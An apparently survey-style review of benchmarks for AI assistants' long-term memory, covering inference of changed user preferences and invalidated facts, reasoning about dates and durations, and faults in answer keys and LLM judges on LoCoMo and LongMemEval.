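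Gemini 4 Argon could also infer many of the changes. In 109 of the 200 questions, the life event was the only evidence of the change, and the model answered 51.4% of these correctly. GPT-6 Astra answered 20.2% correctly, no better than guessing. The claim that models lack this capability fits GPT-6 Astra much better than Gemini 4 Argon.

Even when the new preference was stated outright, GPT-6 Astra missed half of the questions and Gemini 4 Argon nearly a third. The models no longer had to infer anything from the event, so these errors must have other causes. In about half of them, the model chose the superseded preference, which suggests that an old statement can influence a model's answer even when a later one cancels it.

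Some of the options are also unclear. When the same two models read single replies and named the value each expressed, they gave the recorded value about 82% of the time, even though they were told which attribute was being tested. The real questions leave that out. For example, when Mei Ling Chen asks for a "confidence jolt" before her radio debate, one wrong option offers "quick confidence hits" such as slowing down her first sentence. A sensible assistant might choose it because it fits her request, without having forgotten anything about her.

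### What a search can find

Assistants with memory usually search a history instead of rereading it. When Li and colleagues replaced the history with ten messages, chosen by shared words (BM25), similarity of meaning, or date, every method lowered all five models' scores on changed preferences. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 52.1% to between 40.3% and 42.8%. Mem0, a memory system that writes notes as conversations arrive, scored 19.9% with GPT-4.1, about the same as the 19.3% GPT-4.1 reached with the full history.

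The search by shared words found the life event on 18.5% of the questions, less often than picking conversations at random would have (22.1%). A message about a promotion shares few words with a request for advice about leadership style, so a single search based on the request is likely to miss it. An assistant could instead keep a separate list of major events in the user's life and read it before every reply. Li and colleagues did not test this, but the results with shortened histories suggest that it would help only a model that can work out what an event implies. This is consistent with a related test in which GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon wrote notes from the relevant conversations, with instructions to record any changed preferences. They scored 21.5% and 42.0% from the notes, less than from the conversations themselves.

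Xie and colleagues reached a different diagnosis, attributing nearly all failures on DynamicMem to retrieval. Both results may be right, because DynamicMem spreads its evidence across millions of tokens of app logs, whereas HorizonBench gives each event its own conversation.

When searching by date gave it only the ten most recent messages, Claude Opus 4.5 still scored 42.8% on changed preferences, more than twice the rate for guessing. The filter was supposed to remove questions that a model could answer without the history, but it removed only those that at least one of five models answered correctly, and Claude Opus 4.5 was not one of them.

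### Does a promotion fix a new preference?

All these results assume that the answer key is right about what the user wants after the event. In the paper's opening example, a user who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and then prefers direct frameworks. Later she asks whether it is better to be respected or liked. Under the key, a Socratic reply is a failure to update. Yet a new chief executive might value Socratic discussion more than before, because she now has fewer colleagues to think aloud with.

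Annotators' judgments give the answer key some support. Li and colleagues had three annotators infer users' new preferences from the event conversations. The majority chose the recorded value for 86.7% of 60 questions, and for 83.3% of the 36 in which the event was the only evidence. All three chose it for 70% of the questions.

This is far above chance and shows that the new values are rarely arbitrary. But the annotators chose the most likely of five values, and they had a hint from the task that the event mattered. Suppose the probabilities after such a promotion are as follows.

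| What the user wants now | Probability |
|---|---|
| Socratic discussion, as before | 60% |
| Direct frameworks | 25% |
| One of the three other styles | 5% each |

An annotator who thinks the question is about a change will choose direct frameworks, because they are five times as likely as any other new style. All three annotators could agree on this even though there is only a 25% chance that the user wants direct frameworks. An assistant that hasn't been told of any change should stay with Socratic discussion, but the benchmark would mark that choice as an error.

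The probabilities are invented, but HorizonBench has a similar imbalance. Most life events in its histories change no preferences, while most of its questions are about preferences that did change. In the human surveys behind the generator, too, only a minority of events were followed by large changes. An assistant that expects people to stay mostly the same would be right about most events and still do badly on the test. Researchers could separate a reasonable default from a missed inference by asking annotators whether the preference changed at all, and letting them answer that they can't tell from the event.

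The 42 questions on which all three annotators chose the recorded value are a fairer test because their answers are less doubtful. The original 25 models did hardly better on these, answering 29.9% correctly, so doubtful answers in the key do not explain their low scores. But Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest model, answered 76.2% of them correctly from the full history, compared with 63.5% in the sample of 200. The samples differ and the set of 42 is small, but some of Gemini 4 Argon's errors may be on questions where people would also disagree.

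### Facts that an event rules out

An event can show that a fact no longer holds more reliably than it can show what a user now prefers. *STALE* (Chao, Bai et al., 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one invalid without denying it. In half of them, both remarks concern the same fact. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, a change in one fact affects another, as when a user who cycles to work every day later says that he broke his leg playing basketball.

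One language model wrote the earlier remarks, and a second wrote the later ones and also checked the pairs. People then reviewed and edited the results. The generator placed each pair in a history of 50 sessions, about 152,000 tokens long, with filler from *LongMemEval*. Every scenario has three questions:

- **Direct question:** does the user still cycle to work?
- **False premise:** since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan?
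- **Practical request:** can you suggest a commute plan for this week?

The table gives the percentage of correct responses, first for same-fact scenarios, then for scenarios with indirect consequences. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from the code page, *STALE and CUP-Mem*.

| System | Direct question | False premise | Practical request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
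| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.5 / 21 | 10 / 9 | 42.5 / 36.5 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
| CUPMem, running on GPT-4o mini | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 | 68.0 |

Models did better when both remarks concerned the same fact, and far worse when the question assumed that the old fact was still true. A false premise seems to keep a system from using information it has. In one case, the memory system LightMem correctly answered that a user had moved from Seattle to Austin, then gave Seattle-specific advice when a question assumed he still lived there.

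LightMem retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the false-premise questions but still failed 99% of those. The problem began when it stored the evidence. In 60.5% of cases, the outdated entry was among the three it compared with the new one, but it marked only 3.3% of these outdated entries as needing an update. CUPMem, which Chao and colleagues designed in response, checks whether each old fact still holds when it stores new evidence. It can also mark the current value as unknown when an event rules out the old value without supplying a new one. For example, a broken leg rules out cycling but doesn't show whether the user will take the bus or work from home.

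The scores favor cautious systems, because the old fact is out of date in all 400 scenarios. The LLM judge passes a direct answer if the answer recognizes that the old information is "possibly" no longer valid. An assistant that doubted every old fact would pass all the direct questions and probably most of the false premises. Even if it failed every practical request, it could score up to 66.7%, almost as much as CUPMem. CUPMem passes some practical requests, though it scores well below Gemini 3.1 Pro on them, and the benchmark doesn't measure how often it would discard a fact that was still true. *PACMI* (2026) includes such facts in its 100 cases, so it can also detect a system that discards too much.

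Some of the events are also weaker evidence of a change than a broken leg. In one published pair, a user who has settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot after dry heat drove it indoors. The expected conclusion is that the user no longer lives in Portland, but he could be on holiday in Arizona.

Systems have also improved since these first results. *TRACE* (2026) reports overall scores of 91% and 90% with a Gemini model on two groups of 64 scenarios that involve indirect consequences. Current systems therefore seem able to infer that an event has made a fact invalid, at least when every scenario contains such an event.

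### When the assistant should ask

Someone who breaks a leg can't cycle for a while but still likes cycling. An assistant that deleted this preference would give poor advice once the leg had healed. Chao and colleagues ask each question while the new circumstances still apply, so they don't test whether the assistant returns to the old fact afterwards. *PairPref* (2026) tests a related distinction by keeping a preference and a request fixed while changing the situation, so that the preference should guide the reply in one version but not the other.

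The user can tell whether a preference has ended, even if the assistant can't. *Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (2026) separates matters on which the user is the authority, such as intentions and preferences, from those that an outside source can settle, such as schedules. Nadia's calendar could confirm her long hours, but only she can say whether she still enjoys a three-hour recipe on a weeknight.

Asking about everything would be unbearable, however. With ten life events and 30 areas of preference, an assistant that checked each area after each event would ask 300 questions in six months. It makes more sense to wait for a request that depends on the answer, then compare the cost of a question with the cost of a mistake. If $p$ is the probability of the most likely preference, $L$ the cost of acting on the wrong one and $c$ the cost of asking, the assistant should ask when

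$$(1-p)L > c.$$

For the new chief executive, $p$ might be only 60%, but a reply in the wrong style would waste only a few seconds of her time. The assistant could give a short direct answer and offer to talk the question through. Booking a cycling holiday for someone with a broken leg would be a much worse mistake, so it would be worth asking him first even if the assistant were fairly sure that he had recovered.

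Little is known about how users would feel about such questions. In interviews for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), people described AI companions that kept outdated information, such as a cold from weeks earlier. Nobody argued against being asked before a companion used a memory, though the study notes that this does not show they all wanted to confirm every use.

HorizonBench cannot reward a good question, because each of its five replies commits to one value. A test that rewards good questions could use a live user simulator to answer them. *Why Bother Me Again?* already gives its simulator a note of what the user wants after each scripted event, and a similar simulator could use such notes to answer the assistant. The test could then deduct a small penalty for each question and score the reply that follows.

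## Testing reasoning about dates, durations and order

An assistant may know that Nadia has a new job without knowing when she started it. Benchmarks test knowledge of time with four kinds of question, each requiring different information from the history.

| Question | Example | What the assistant needs | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did something happen? | When did I start my job? | The session date, to work out "next Monday" | 10 March 2025 |
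| How long did it last? | How many days have I been in my job? | The start date and the date of the question | 175, on 1 September |
| What came first? | Did I start the job before I asked for a steak recipe? | The order of the two events | Yes |
| What was true on a given date? | Did I already have the job on 7 March? | The period in which the fact was true | No |

The third kind is often the easiest, because the order of the sessions may give the answer without any dates. That shortcut fails when the user mentions events out of order. If Nadia said in June that she had broken her wrist in February, the injury would come before the job, even though she mentioned it later.

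### Counting from the right day

The "next Monday" on which Nadia starts her job is most likely 10 March. From then until 1 September there are 21 more days in March, then five full months and one day:

$$21 + 30 + 31 + 30 + 31 + 31 + 1 = 175.$$

An assistant that counts from the session date, 5 March, gets 180.

A test may not detect this mistake. *LongMemEval*'s judge allows an error of one, whether the answer is in days, weeks or months. If Nadia asks for days, 180 is five too many and the assistant fails. If she asks for weeks, the correct answer is 25, and 180 days is a little under 26 weeks, so the assistant passes. If she asks for months, both dates give "nearly six".

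Some tolerance is reasonable, since a person who counts both the first and the last day would get 176 days instead of 175. But an error of one unit is less than 1% of 175 days, 4% of 25 weeks and about 17% of six months. A question about days is therefore a much stricter test than one about months, even for the same event.

We can't infer when Nadia moved from the date she started the job. If she did live in Leeds on 13 January and in Bristol on 15 July, as she said, she moved between those dates. By 1 September, she had therefore lived in Bristol for between 48 and 231 days. The best answer to "How long have I lived in Bristol?" is that she never said when she moved, perhaps followed by this range.

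In the script from the earlier example, she moved on 1 March, so the correct answer is 184 days. An assistant that assumes she moved on the day she started work would answer 175 days, and the judge would reject it. If the answer in the key is "six months", however, the judge would accept "nearly six months", and the assistant would get credit for an inference that the sessions do not support.

### What three benchmarks ask

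Some of *LongMemEval*'s 133 questions about time depend on session dates, and others depend on expressions in the conversation, such as "last week". Wu and colleagues set the relevant dates by hand. They also rewrote many time expressions, because language models tend to phrase them too formally for casual conversation.

*ATANT v1.1* (Tanguturi, 2026) counts the opening words of LoCoMo's 321 questions about time and finds that 77% (about 247) begin with "when" and 7% (about 22) with "how long". Tanguturi's company has a competing benchmark, but the count is easy to check, and he released the script for it. A high score on these questions is good evidence that a system can find or work out a date, although some of the dates in LoCoMo's answer key are wrong. It is weak evidence that the system can reason about durations, and Tanguturi found that the questions do not test whether a state was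 current or past.

BEAM tests order separately from other relations in time, with two questions of each kind per conversation. The ordering questions require the assistant to reconstruct how information developed over the conversation, so they may test the order in which the user mentioned things as much as the order in which those things happened.

Tavakoli and colleagues score these answers with Kendall's tau-b, which compares two rankings pair by pair. A language model first matches the events in the reply with those in the key. If there are $n$ events, none of them tied, and the reply puts $C$ pairs in the right order and $D$ pairs in the wrong order, the score is

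$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

A reply that lists four events but swaps the last two has five pairs right and one wrong, for a score of 0.67. A perfect order scores 1, a reversed order scores −1, and random orders average 0.

Tau-b extends this formula to rankings with ties, which matter if the reply leaves events out. If the scorer treats missing events as tied for last place, a reply that names only the first two of five events scores $7/\sqrt{10 \times 7} \approx 0.84$, higher than the complete list with one swap. The score would then depend as much on how the scorer treats missing events as on how well the assistant understands time.

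The 2025 results come from the same four superseded models as BEAM's contradiction scores. Ordering scores stayed between 0.16 and 0.27 at every conversation length, even at ten million tokens, where models without a search or memory system received only the latest part of the conversation. A model that has not seen most of the events should be worse at ordering them, so the ordering score is probably not a good measure of memory. On the other questions about time, models that read the conversation directly scored 0.10 to 0.19 at 100,000 tokens and 0.05 or less at ten million, which is closer to what one would expect.

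### Results from 2026

*LycheeMemory V2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful recent comparison, testing its own memory system and several others on LoCoMo and the shorter version of *LongMemEval*. In the results below, GPT-4.1 mini wrote the answers and GPT-4o mini judged them.

| System | LoCoMo, 321 questions about time | *LongMemEval*, 133 questions about time |
|---|---|---|
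| Whole history in the prompt | 79.1% | 48.1% |
| Mem0 | 63.9% | 62.4% |
| A-Mem | 72.9% | 52.6% |
| LightMem | 64.2% | 84.2% |
| TiMem | 84.7% | 72.9% |
| LycheeMemory V2 | 86.6% | 87.2% |

Reading the whole history worked well on LoCoMo, where a conversation has about 16,000 tokens, but poorly on LongMemEval, where a history has about 115,000. LightMem had the opposite pattern. A score on one benchmark does not reliably predict a score on the other, even though both sets of questions are supposed to test reasoning about time.

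LycheeMemory V2 replaces relative expressions with dates when it stores a passage, for example changing "next Monday" to 10 March, because the session date and surrounding sentences are still available then. This works only if the relevant sentences are kept together, so the system tries to divide conversations where the topic changes. When Li, Liu and colleagues divided them mechanically instead, accuracy on LoCoMo's questions about time fell from 86.6% to 75.7%.

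Su, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Dialogue Time*, also file memories by the date of the event. They point out that many systems store each remark as an isolated point in time. A week in Tokyo then becomes several entries, which the assistant has to link before it can work out how long the trip lasted. Their system groups related entries and summarizes them by month.

The memory system answered 69.9% of *LongMemEval*'s questions about time correctly, compared with 31.6% for a model that read the whole history. Su and colleagues then kept the stored memories the same and had newer models write the answers. On the questions about time, Gemini 3 Flash scored 71.4% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 60.9%. On questions about updates, both models beat the original score of 80.8% by more than 11 points. A stronger model may be unable to help with dates if the memory system has already lost them.

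Scores from different studies are hard to compare, even when the benchmark and the answering model are the same. *TiMem* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mem0 scored 59.3% on LoCoMo's questions about time with GPT-4o mini, while Li, Liu and colleagues reported 52.0% for the same combination. The two studies' scores for another system, MemoryOS, also differ by about eight points. If two systems' scores come from separate papers, a gap of that size could easily come from differences in setup. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini are small, older models, so these results are better evidence about memory systems than about how well current models reason about time.

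### When session dates come after the text

Many generators write conversations first and date them afterwards, which can produce impossible timelines. Suppose a program gave each of Nadia's undated sessions a random day in May 2025. She might say on Tuesday 6 May that she starts a job "next Monday", and on 20 May that she has been in it for three months. The first remark puts her start date on 12 May, only eight days before the second remark.

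Dates set by hand should prevent this within *LongMemEval*'s evidence, but its filler sessions may also contain clues about time. If a user wishes the assistant a happy new year in a filler session that the program dates to May, the mistake will not affect a question about a car service, but it could affect an assistant that tries to build a complete timeline of the user's life before it receives the question.

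An assistant can also answer "when" questions by copying the session date if users usually mention events on the day they happen. Copying can work even when the two dates differ, if the expected answer is too coarse to distinguish them. Nadia spoke about her job on 5 March and started on 10 March, so "March 2025" matches both dates. Similarly, if the sessions are in the same order as the events, an assistant can answer an ordering question correctly without understanding any time expressions.

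The dates may reveal which sessions contain the evidence. If a generator spread its evidence sessions over a year and put all the filler into one month, an assistant could find the evidence from the dates alone. *LongMemEval* avoids this by fitting the filler around the evidence.

Benchmark makers could measure these shortcuts with a simple baseline that answers every "when" question with the date of the session that mentions the event, counts durations from that date, and orders events by their first mention. Nadia's job would be a useful item if the question asked for days, because the baseline would answer 180. Questions the baseline answers correctly don't test reasoning about time, though they may still test whether a system can find the right session.

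### The same question on different dates

An as-of-date question asks what was true at a particular point in the user's life. It can name a past date, as in "Where did I live on 1 February?" Alternatively, the tester can stop the history at several points and ask "Where do I live?" at each one. If the record has a series of values $v_i$, each true from date $s_i$ until date $e_i$, then the answer on date $t$ is the $v_i$ for which

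$$s_i \le t < e_i.$$

A fair answer key also needs the date when the user revealed the fact. Nadia's script has her moving to Bristol on 1 March, but by 3 March her only session is one in which she lives in Leeds. An assistant that answers "Leeds" on 3 March has used its evidence correctly but would be marked wrong. To catch such questions, a check that the answer is available must use only the sessions up to the question's date.

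Spencer asked questions in the second way, after three, six and nine weeks of history. The test covered six users and 108 questions, and each system answered every question three times at each point. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the answers and Claude Sonnet 5 judged them.

| What the answering model received | Week 3 | Week 6 | Week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A summary of limited size | 81.2% | 79.6% | 78.4% |
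| Records found by similarity | 75.3% | 68.8% | 74.7% |
| Facts from a graph of unlimited size | 75.9% | 79.0% | 90.4% |
| A layered system with a graph and a summary | 80.2% | 85.8% | 93.2% |
| The whole history | 82.4% | 85.8% | 88.9% |
| Nothing | 16.0% | 16.4% | 16.7% |

At week 3, the summary was ahead of the graph by 17 answers out of 324, but by week 9 the graph was ahead by 39. A benchmark that stopped after three weeks would have ranked the summary higher, even though it did worse six weeks later.

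Spencer attributes the reversal to forgetting. The summary has a size limit, so a language model removes old material to make room. On questions about the earliest part of the history, accuracy with the summary fell from 96% to 72%, while accuracy with the graph rose from 94% to 100%. With the whole history, 160 of 162 answers to such questions were correct over the three points, so the old information was still usable when it was kept. Accuracy with similarity search fell from 89% to 70% although it deletes nothing, apparently because it returned newer, similar records instead of the old ones.

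Forgetting accounts for only part of the reversal, however. The questions about early material make up 54 of the 324 answers at each point.

| Correct answers | Summary, week 3 | Summary, week 9 | Graph, week 3 | Graph, week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early material (54) | 52 | 39 | 51 | 54 |
| Everything else (270) | 211 | 215 | 195 | 239 |

The graph went from 17 answers behind the summary to 39 ahead, a change of 56. Questions about early material contributed 16 of these. The other 40 came mostly from the graph's improvement on the remaining questions. The summary also improved slightly on those, so forgetting cannot explain this part of the change. The ranking would have reversed even without the questions about early material.

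The sample of six users is also very small. Spencer found that by week 9 the gap between the graph and the summary had moved in the graph's favor for five users and had not changed for the sixth. If history length had no systematic effect, each user's change would be as likely to favor the summary as the graph. There are $2^6 = 64$ ways to assign directions to six users, and four give a result at least as extreme as the observed one, so $p = 4/64 \approx 0.063$.

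Spencer then had DeepSeek V3.2, a model from another company, judge all the answers again. This time the gap moved towards the graph for all six users, which gives $p = 2/64 \approx 0.031$, the lowest value possible with six users. DeepSeek was considerably stricter than Claude. Across both of Spencer's datasets, it rejected 1,029 answers that Claude had accepted and accepted 54 that Claude had rejected. Since the reversal held under such a different judge, it is unlikely to be a quirk of the scoring. But DeepSeek judged the same answers about the same six users, so this check adds no evidence that other users would give the same result.

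One of the other results did depend on which model judged the answers. The layered system beat the whole history at week 9 when Claude was the judge, but the whole history led by 272 correct answers to 260 when DeepSeek was.

The histories were also short in tokens, which matters more than their length in weeks. The longest had about 5,000 tokens, which a current model can read at once. The summary took up about 1,200 tokens throughout. A larger summary would have discarded less, and a more talkative user would have filled it sooner, so there is no reason to expect the ranking to change between week 3 and week 9 in other tests. Researchers would do better to report how much text a system has to compress than how many weeks the text covers.

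### What a stored note loses

A memory system can keep both a fact and its date and still lose information about time. If Nadia says in March, "I'm staying with a friend in Bristol", she suggests that the arrangement is temporary. If the system records this as "Nadia stays with a friend in Bristol", an assistant that reads the note in September has less reason to wonder whether she has moved out.

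*Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts* (Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss with a benchmark called LAPSE. Each item is a pair of statements that differ only in verb form, such as "I am working at Corvida" and "I work at Corvida". The pairs cover eight kinds of fact, including jobs, cars, classes and places to stay. In the main test, three language models wrote a note from each statement. In 210 of 381 pairs, the model changed the "is working" form to "works" and left the "works" form alone. The opposite never happened, in this test or in a wider set of 11 models.

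The same thing happened in existing memory systems, though at very different rates.

| What wrote the notes | "Is working" became "works" |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 87 of 128 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71 of 128 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52 of 125 |
| Mem0, running on DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49 of 128 |
| Mem0, running on Gemini 3 Flash | 15 of 128 |
| Graphiti, running on DeepSeek V4 Flash | 47 of 95 |
| Letta, another memory system, running on DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62 of 90 |

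Explicit phrases were not always safer. Mem0 running on DeepSeek V4 Flash dropped "for now" from 91 of 128 notes, usually leaving only a date.

Models can also treat a statement about something that may be finished as a current fact. Somebody who says "I have worked at Corvida" may well have left. The three models in the main test turned 94 of 206 statements of this form into facts about the present. Results were much better with an explicit end date, which the memory systems kept in their notes. When three models read such notes after the end date, they almost always treated the current situation as unknown.

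These rates come from invented sentences, and the loss seems to be less common elsewhere. Panthi and colleagues also tested statements from real conversations, LoCoMo and *LongMemEval*. When the verb was the only sign that something was ongoing, each of the three models lost it in five to nine cases out of fewer than 30.

It is less clear how much the loss matters. Notes about a person are normally in the simple present, and "I'm working at Corvida" can describe a job that lasts decades. Panthi and colleagues tested the effect by giving models a dated note and a request that depended on it. The model could act on the note or first ask the user to confirm it.

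| Model and age of the note | Acted on "works" without asking | Acted on "is working" without asking |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, eight months | 64% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, one month | 46% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one month | 53% | 49% |
| Kimi K2.6, three months | 58% | 66% |

GLM-5.2 treated the two forms very differently, while Kimi K2.6 was more willing to act on the form that suggests a temporary situation. Some other models always asked about notes at least a month old, and one never asked. Panthi and colleagues counted how often a model acted but didn't measure how often acting was wrong, so the results don't show that users would be better off with the original verb. They do show that changing the verb can alter an assistant's behavior.

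Telling the model to preserve tense does not reliably prevent its loss. The instruction eliminated the loss for GPT-5.6 Luna but raised it from 59% to 100% for OLMo 2 32B, an open-weight model. Storing the user's own words next to a short version of the fact and the date was more promising. GLM-5.2 hardly distinguished between "works" and "is working" when it used free-text notes, but with these fuller records it acted only on the "works" version in 113 pairs and only on the "is working" version in 18.

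An empty field can also mislead a model. Graphiti has a field for the date on which a fact stopped being true, and it leaves the field blank if it hasn't been given that date, even if the fact is no longer true. When Panthi and colleagues showed the models a blank field as "valid until: not set", the models became more confident that an ongoing situation still held.

Existing tests would probably miss an assistant's failure to notice whether a user presented a fact as temporary. Panthi and colleagues looked for questions that test this in LoCoMo and LongMemEval and found none. A benchmark with validity intervals could include them. Its generator would have Nadia say in March that she is staying with a friend, never mention the friend again, and ask in September for directions home. The answer key would accept a reply that checks where she is living now.

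## Errors in synthetic histories, answer keys and judges

An assistant can lose a mark for a correct answer because of a fault in the history, the answer key or the judge. One LoCoMo question is "What might John's degree be in?", and the key gives political science, public administration or public affairs. However, Jonelagadda, Hahn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mnemosyne* that in the session the key cites as evidence, John shares a certificate for a university degree in graphic design.

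### From a stray certificate to a wrong mark

The word "might" means the question calls for an inference, and whoever wrote the key either missed the certificate or ignored it. LoCoMo's speakers share pictures found by searching for stock photos, and if the certificate was one of these, perhaps nobody chose graphic design as John's subject. LoCoMo's event graphs could not establish his subject, because they record events rather than facts such as a person's degree.

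| Answer | Support in the conversation | Mark under the key |
|---|---|---|
| Political science | An inference from other remarks | Correct |
| Graphic design | The certificate | Wrong |
| Mechanical engineering | John lost a job at a mechanical engineering company | Wrong |

Jonelagadda and colleagues' memory system answered "Mechanical Engineering", and the judge marked it wrong. They argue that the answer is well supported, because John may also have found work with a tech company's hardware team. But a certificate is better evidence of a degree than a job is, so the judge was probably right to reject the answer, although for the wrong reason. The answer key is unfair because an assistant that read the session carefully and answered "graphic design" would be marked wrong, while one that overlooked the certificate and guessed "political science" would be marked right.

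The human editors who corrected LoCoMo's conversations had no reason to change this one, because John does not contradict himself. The conflict appears only when someone compares the conversation with the answer key.

Other keys in LoCoMo are defensible guesses rather than errors, and an assistant that remembers everything in the conversations can still answer differently. Petrov, Gusak and colleagues (2026), in *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory*, cite a question about John's financial status. The expected answer is "Middle-class or wealthy", and the only evidence cited is his remark that his children "have so much and others don't". Another question asks which personality traits Melanie might say Caroline has. The key lists "thoughtful, authentic, driven", and Jonelagadda and colleagues report that the judge rejected "inspiring, strong, passionate", which other sessions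 support.

### Two audits of LoCoMo's key

The larger audit, Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026), covers 1,540 questions and finds 99 wrong answers in the key, or 6.4%. The firm has its own memory product. Spencer notes that the audit has not been peer-reviewed but that its materials are public, so anyone can check the 99 cases.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LazyMem*, checked a smaller part of the benchmark while testing their memory system. Three annotators reviewed the 314 questions about LoCoMo's last two conversations, consulting the full history where they suspected a mistake, and found 19 faulty answer keys (6.1%). Because this rate is similar to the one Penfield Labs found, Penfield Labs probably did not greatly exaggerate the problem, though the two audits may have flagged different questions.

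Both audits describe much the same types of error:

- **Wrong speaker.** In 24 of Penfield Labs' 99 cases, the question or key attributes a statement to the wrong person. An assistant that tracks the speakers correctly will disagree with the key.
- **Wrong date.** In one case, a speaker says "last Saturday" on a Thursday, and the key gives the date of the Sunday. An assistant that counts back five days to the Saturday loses the mark. Yu and colleagues also found incorrect dates, as well as claims about time that the conversation does not support.
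- **Facts missing from the conversation.** One key expects "Ferrari 488 GTB", but the speaker says only "this beauty" and the picture's caption mentions a red sports car. The model name appears only in the search phrase for the picture, which memory systems do not receive.

Neither Penfield Labs' summary nor Yu and colleagues' appendix gives the number of errors that concern dates. If many do, they would affect the earlier comparisons of temporal reasoning, because LoCoMo has only 321 questions about time. For example, if 30 of the 99 errors were in those questions, the answer key would be wrong for more than 9% of them.

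The errors also spread to later benchmarks. LoCoMo-Plus, a 2025 extension of LoCoMo, adds questions that require inference but, according to Penfield Labs, keeps all 1,540 original questions unchanged.

### Judges that accept too much or too little

Penfield Labs also tested the judge, GPT-4o mini, using instructions from published evaluations. They wrote a deliberately wrong but on-topic answer to each of the 1,540 questions. The judge accepted 62.81% of these answers.

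The judge caught about 89% of specific errors, such as a wrong name or date, but accepted nearly two-thirds of the vague answers, so the 62.81% must consist mostly of vague answers. If the correct answer were that Nadia started work in Bristol on 10 March, a vague answer might be that she had talked about a new job. By accepting it, the judge would reward a system that found the right conversation but not the fact.

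Yu and colleagues found almost the opposite with another judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Their annotators checked all 3,768 marks it gave to 12 methods on the 314 questions. Of these, 294 were wrong, and in 293 of those the judge had rejected a correct answer. Based on the published scores, the methods gave roughly 2,480 correct answers and 1,280 wrong ones, so the judge rejected about 12% of the correct answers and accepted only one of the wrong ones.

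Both results can be true. Penfield Labs chose wrong answers that a judge might accept, whereas Yu and colleagues used the systems' own answers. A system that fails to find a fact may say so or give a wrong name, and a judge can easily reject either reply. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is also a much newer model than GPT-4o mini, and the instructions may have differed. Nobody seems to have given both judges both sets of answers, which would show how much each difference matters.

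Yu and colleagues describe several causes of wrong marks:

- A difference in wording can lead the judge to reject an equivalent answer, such as "3" for "3 weddings".
- The judge may not recognize that "last week" refers to the date in the key.
- A cautious remark such as "no exact date is given" can make the judge ignore a correct answer that precedes it.
- Shared keywords can hide a factual error, for example when the right name appears next to the wrong length of time.

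Some of the 293 rejections may be due to errors in the answer key rather than the judge, since a judge following its instructions would reject a correct answer that differs from a wrong key. The 19 questions with faulty keys account for 228 of the 3,768 marks, but Yu and colleagues do not say how many of the rejections are among those 228.

The two kinds of judge error affect comparisons differently. Suppose a system answers a share $p$ of the questions correctly, and the judge rejects a share $r$ of correct answers and accepts a share $a$ of wrong ones. The expected score is

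$$s = p(1-r) + (1-p)a.$$

If $r$ and $a$ are the same for two systems, the difference between their expected scores is

$$s_1 - s_2 = (p_1 - p_2)(1 - r - a).$$

With $r = 0$ and $a = 0.63$, a real difference of 20 points shrinks to 7.4, but the better system still scores higher. Penfield Labs' claim that differences smaller than 63% cannot be interpreted is therefore too strong.

The ranking can change if the judge treats the systems differently. Suppose one system knows 60% of the answers and admits it doesn't know the rest. Another knows 50% and gives vague answers to the rest. If the judge rejects every admission and accepts 63% of the vague answers, the first system scores 60% and the second 81.5%.

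Yu and colleagues' results contain a milder example. On LoCoMo, the memory system NanoMemory scored 68% and a plain search that returned 50 messages scored 66%. But the judge had wrongly rejected 13 of NanoMemory's answers and 25 of the search's. With these errors corrected, NanoMemory scored 72% and the search scored 74%.

### Judging the same answers again

LongMemEval has had less scrutiny. In *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (September 2026, revised 1 October), Chanhnourack tested his own memory product, Archivist, on all 500 questions. Archivist selected sessions for each question, and Claude Opus wrote the answers. GPT-4o, given slightly modified instructions, judged 479 and 475 answers correct in two complete runs.

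Chanhnourack then sent the first run's answers, unchanged, to the same judge again. Three marks changed, two from right to wrong and one from wrong to right, which gave a score of 478. The reported score for Chronos, another memory system, was also 478. The order of the top two systems in the table could therefore depend on which of the judge's gradings was used.

Repeating a test on one day can understate this variation. On 30 September, GPT-4o marked both runs' answers to 72 questions about updates three times with the original LongMemEval instructions and three times with the modified ones. Each answer got the same mark all three times under the same instructions. But one answer that had passed under the modified instructions at the beginning of September now failed all three times. It passed under the original instructions, and the marks from the two sets of instructions differed only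 on that question.

Another judge, GLM-5.3, agreed with GPT-4o on 493 of the 500 marks in each run. In the first run, GPT-4o gave the higher mark in all seven disagreements. Five of them were on questions where the correct response is that the user never gave the information. Some replies corrected the false premise but then answered anyway. The judges differ on whether to count such replies as correct, so averaging more of their marks would not settle which rule a benchmark should use.

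Chanhnourack also found one definite error in LongMemEval's key, which gives "15 weeks" between two events that are 81 days (11 weeks and four days) apart. He lists seven more questions with disputable answers, including one about how much a user spent on workshops in the past four months. The key's total of $720 includes $500 for a workshop on 15 and 16 March, but the question is dated 26 February. The user mentions the fee that same day, but talks about the workshop as if it were already over.

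As in John's case, the error starts in the history. If the user paid in advance, $720 could be right, but she could not have attended yet. If she meant March of the previous year, the workshop falls outside the four months and the total is $220. Grok 4.6 answered $220 and was marked wrong, while Claude Opus answered $720 and was marked right, so an assistant that checks the dates is at a disadvantage here.

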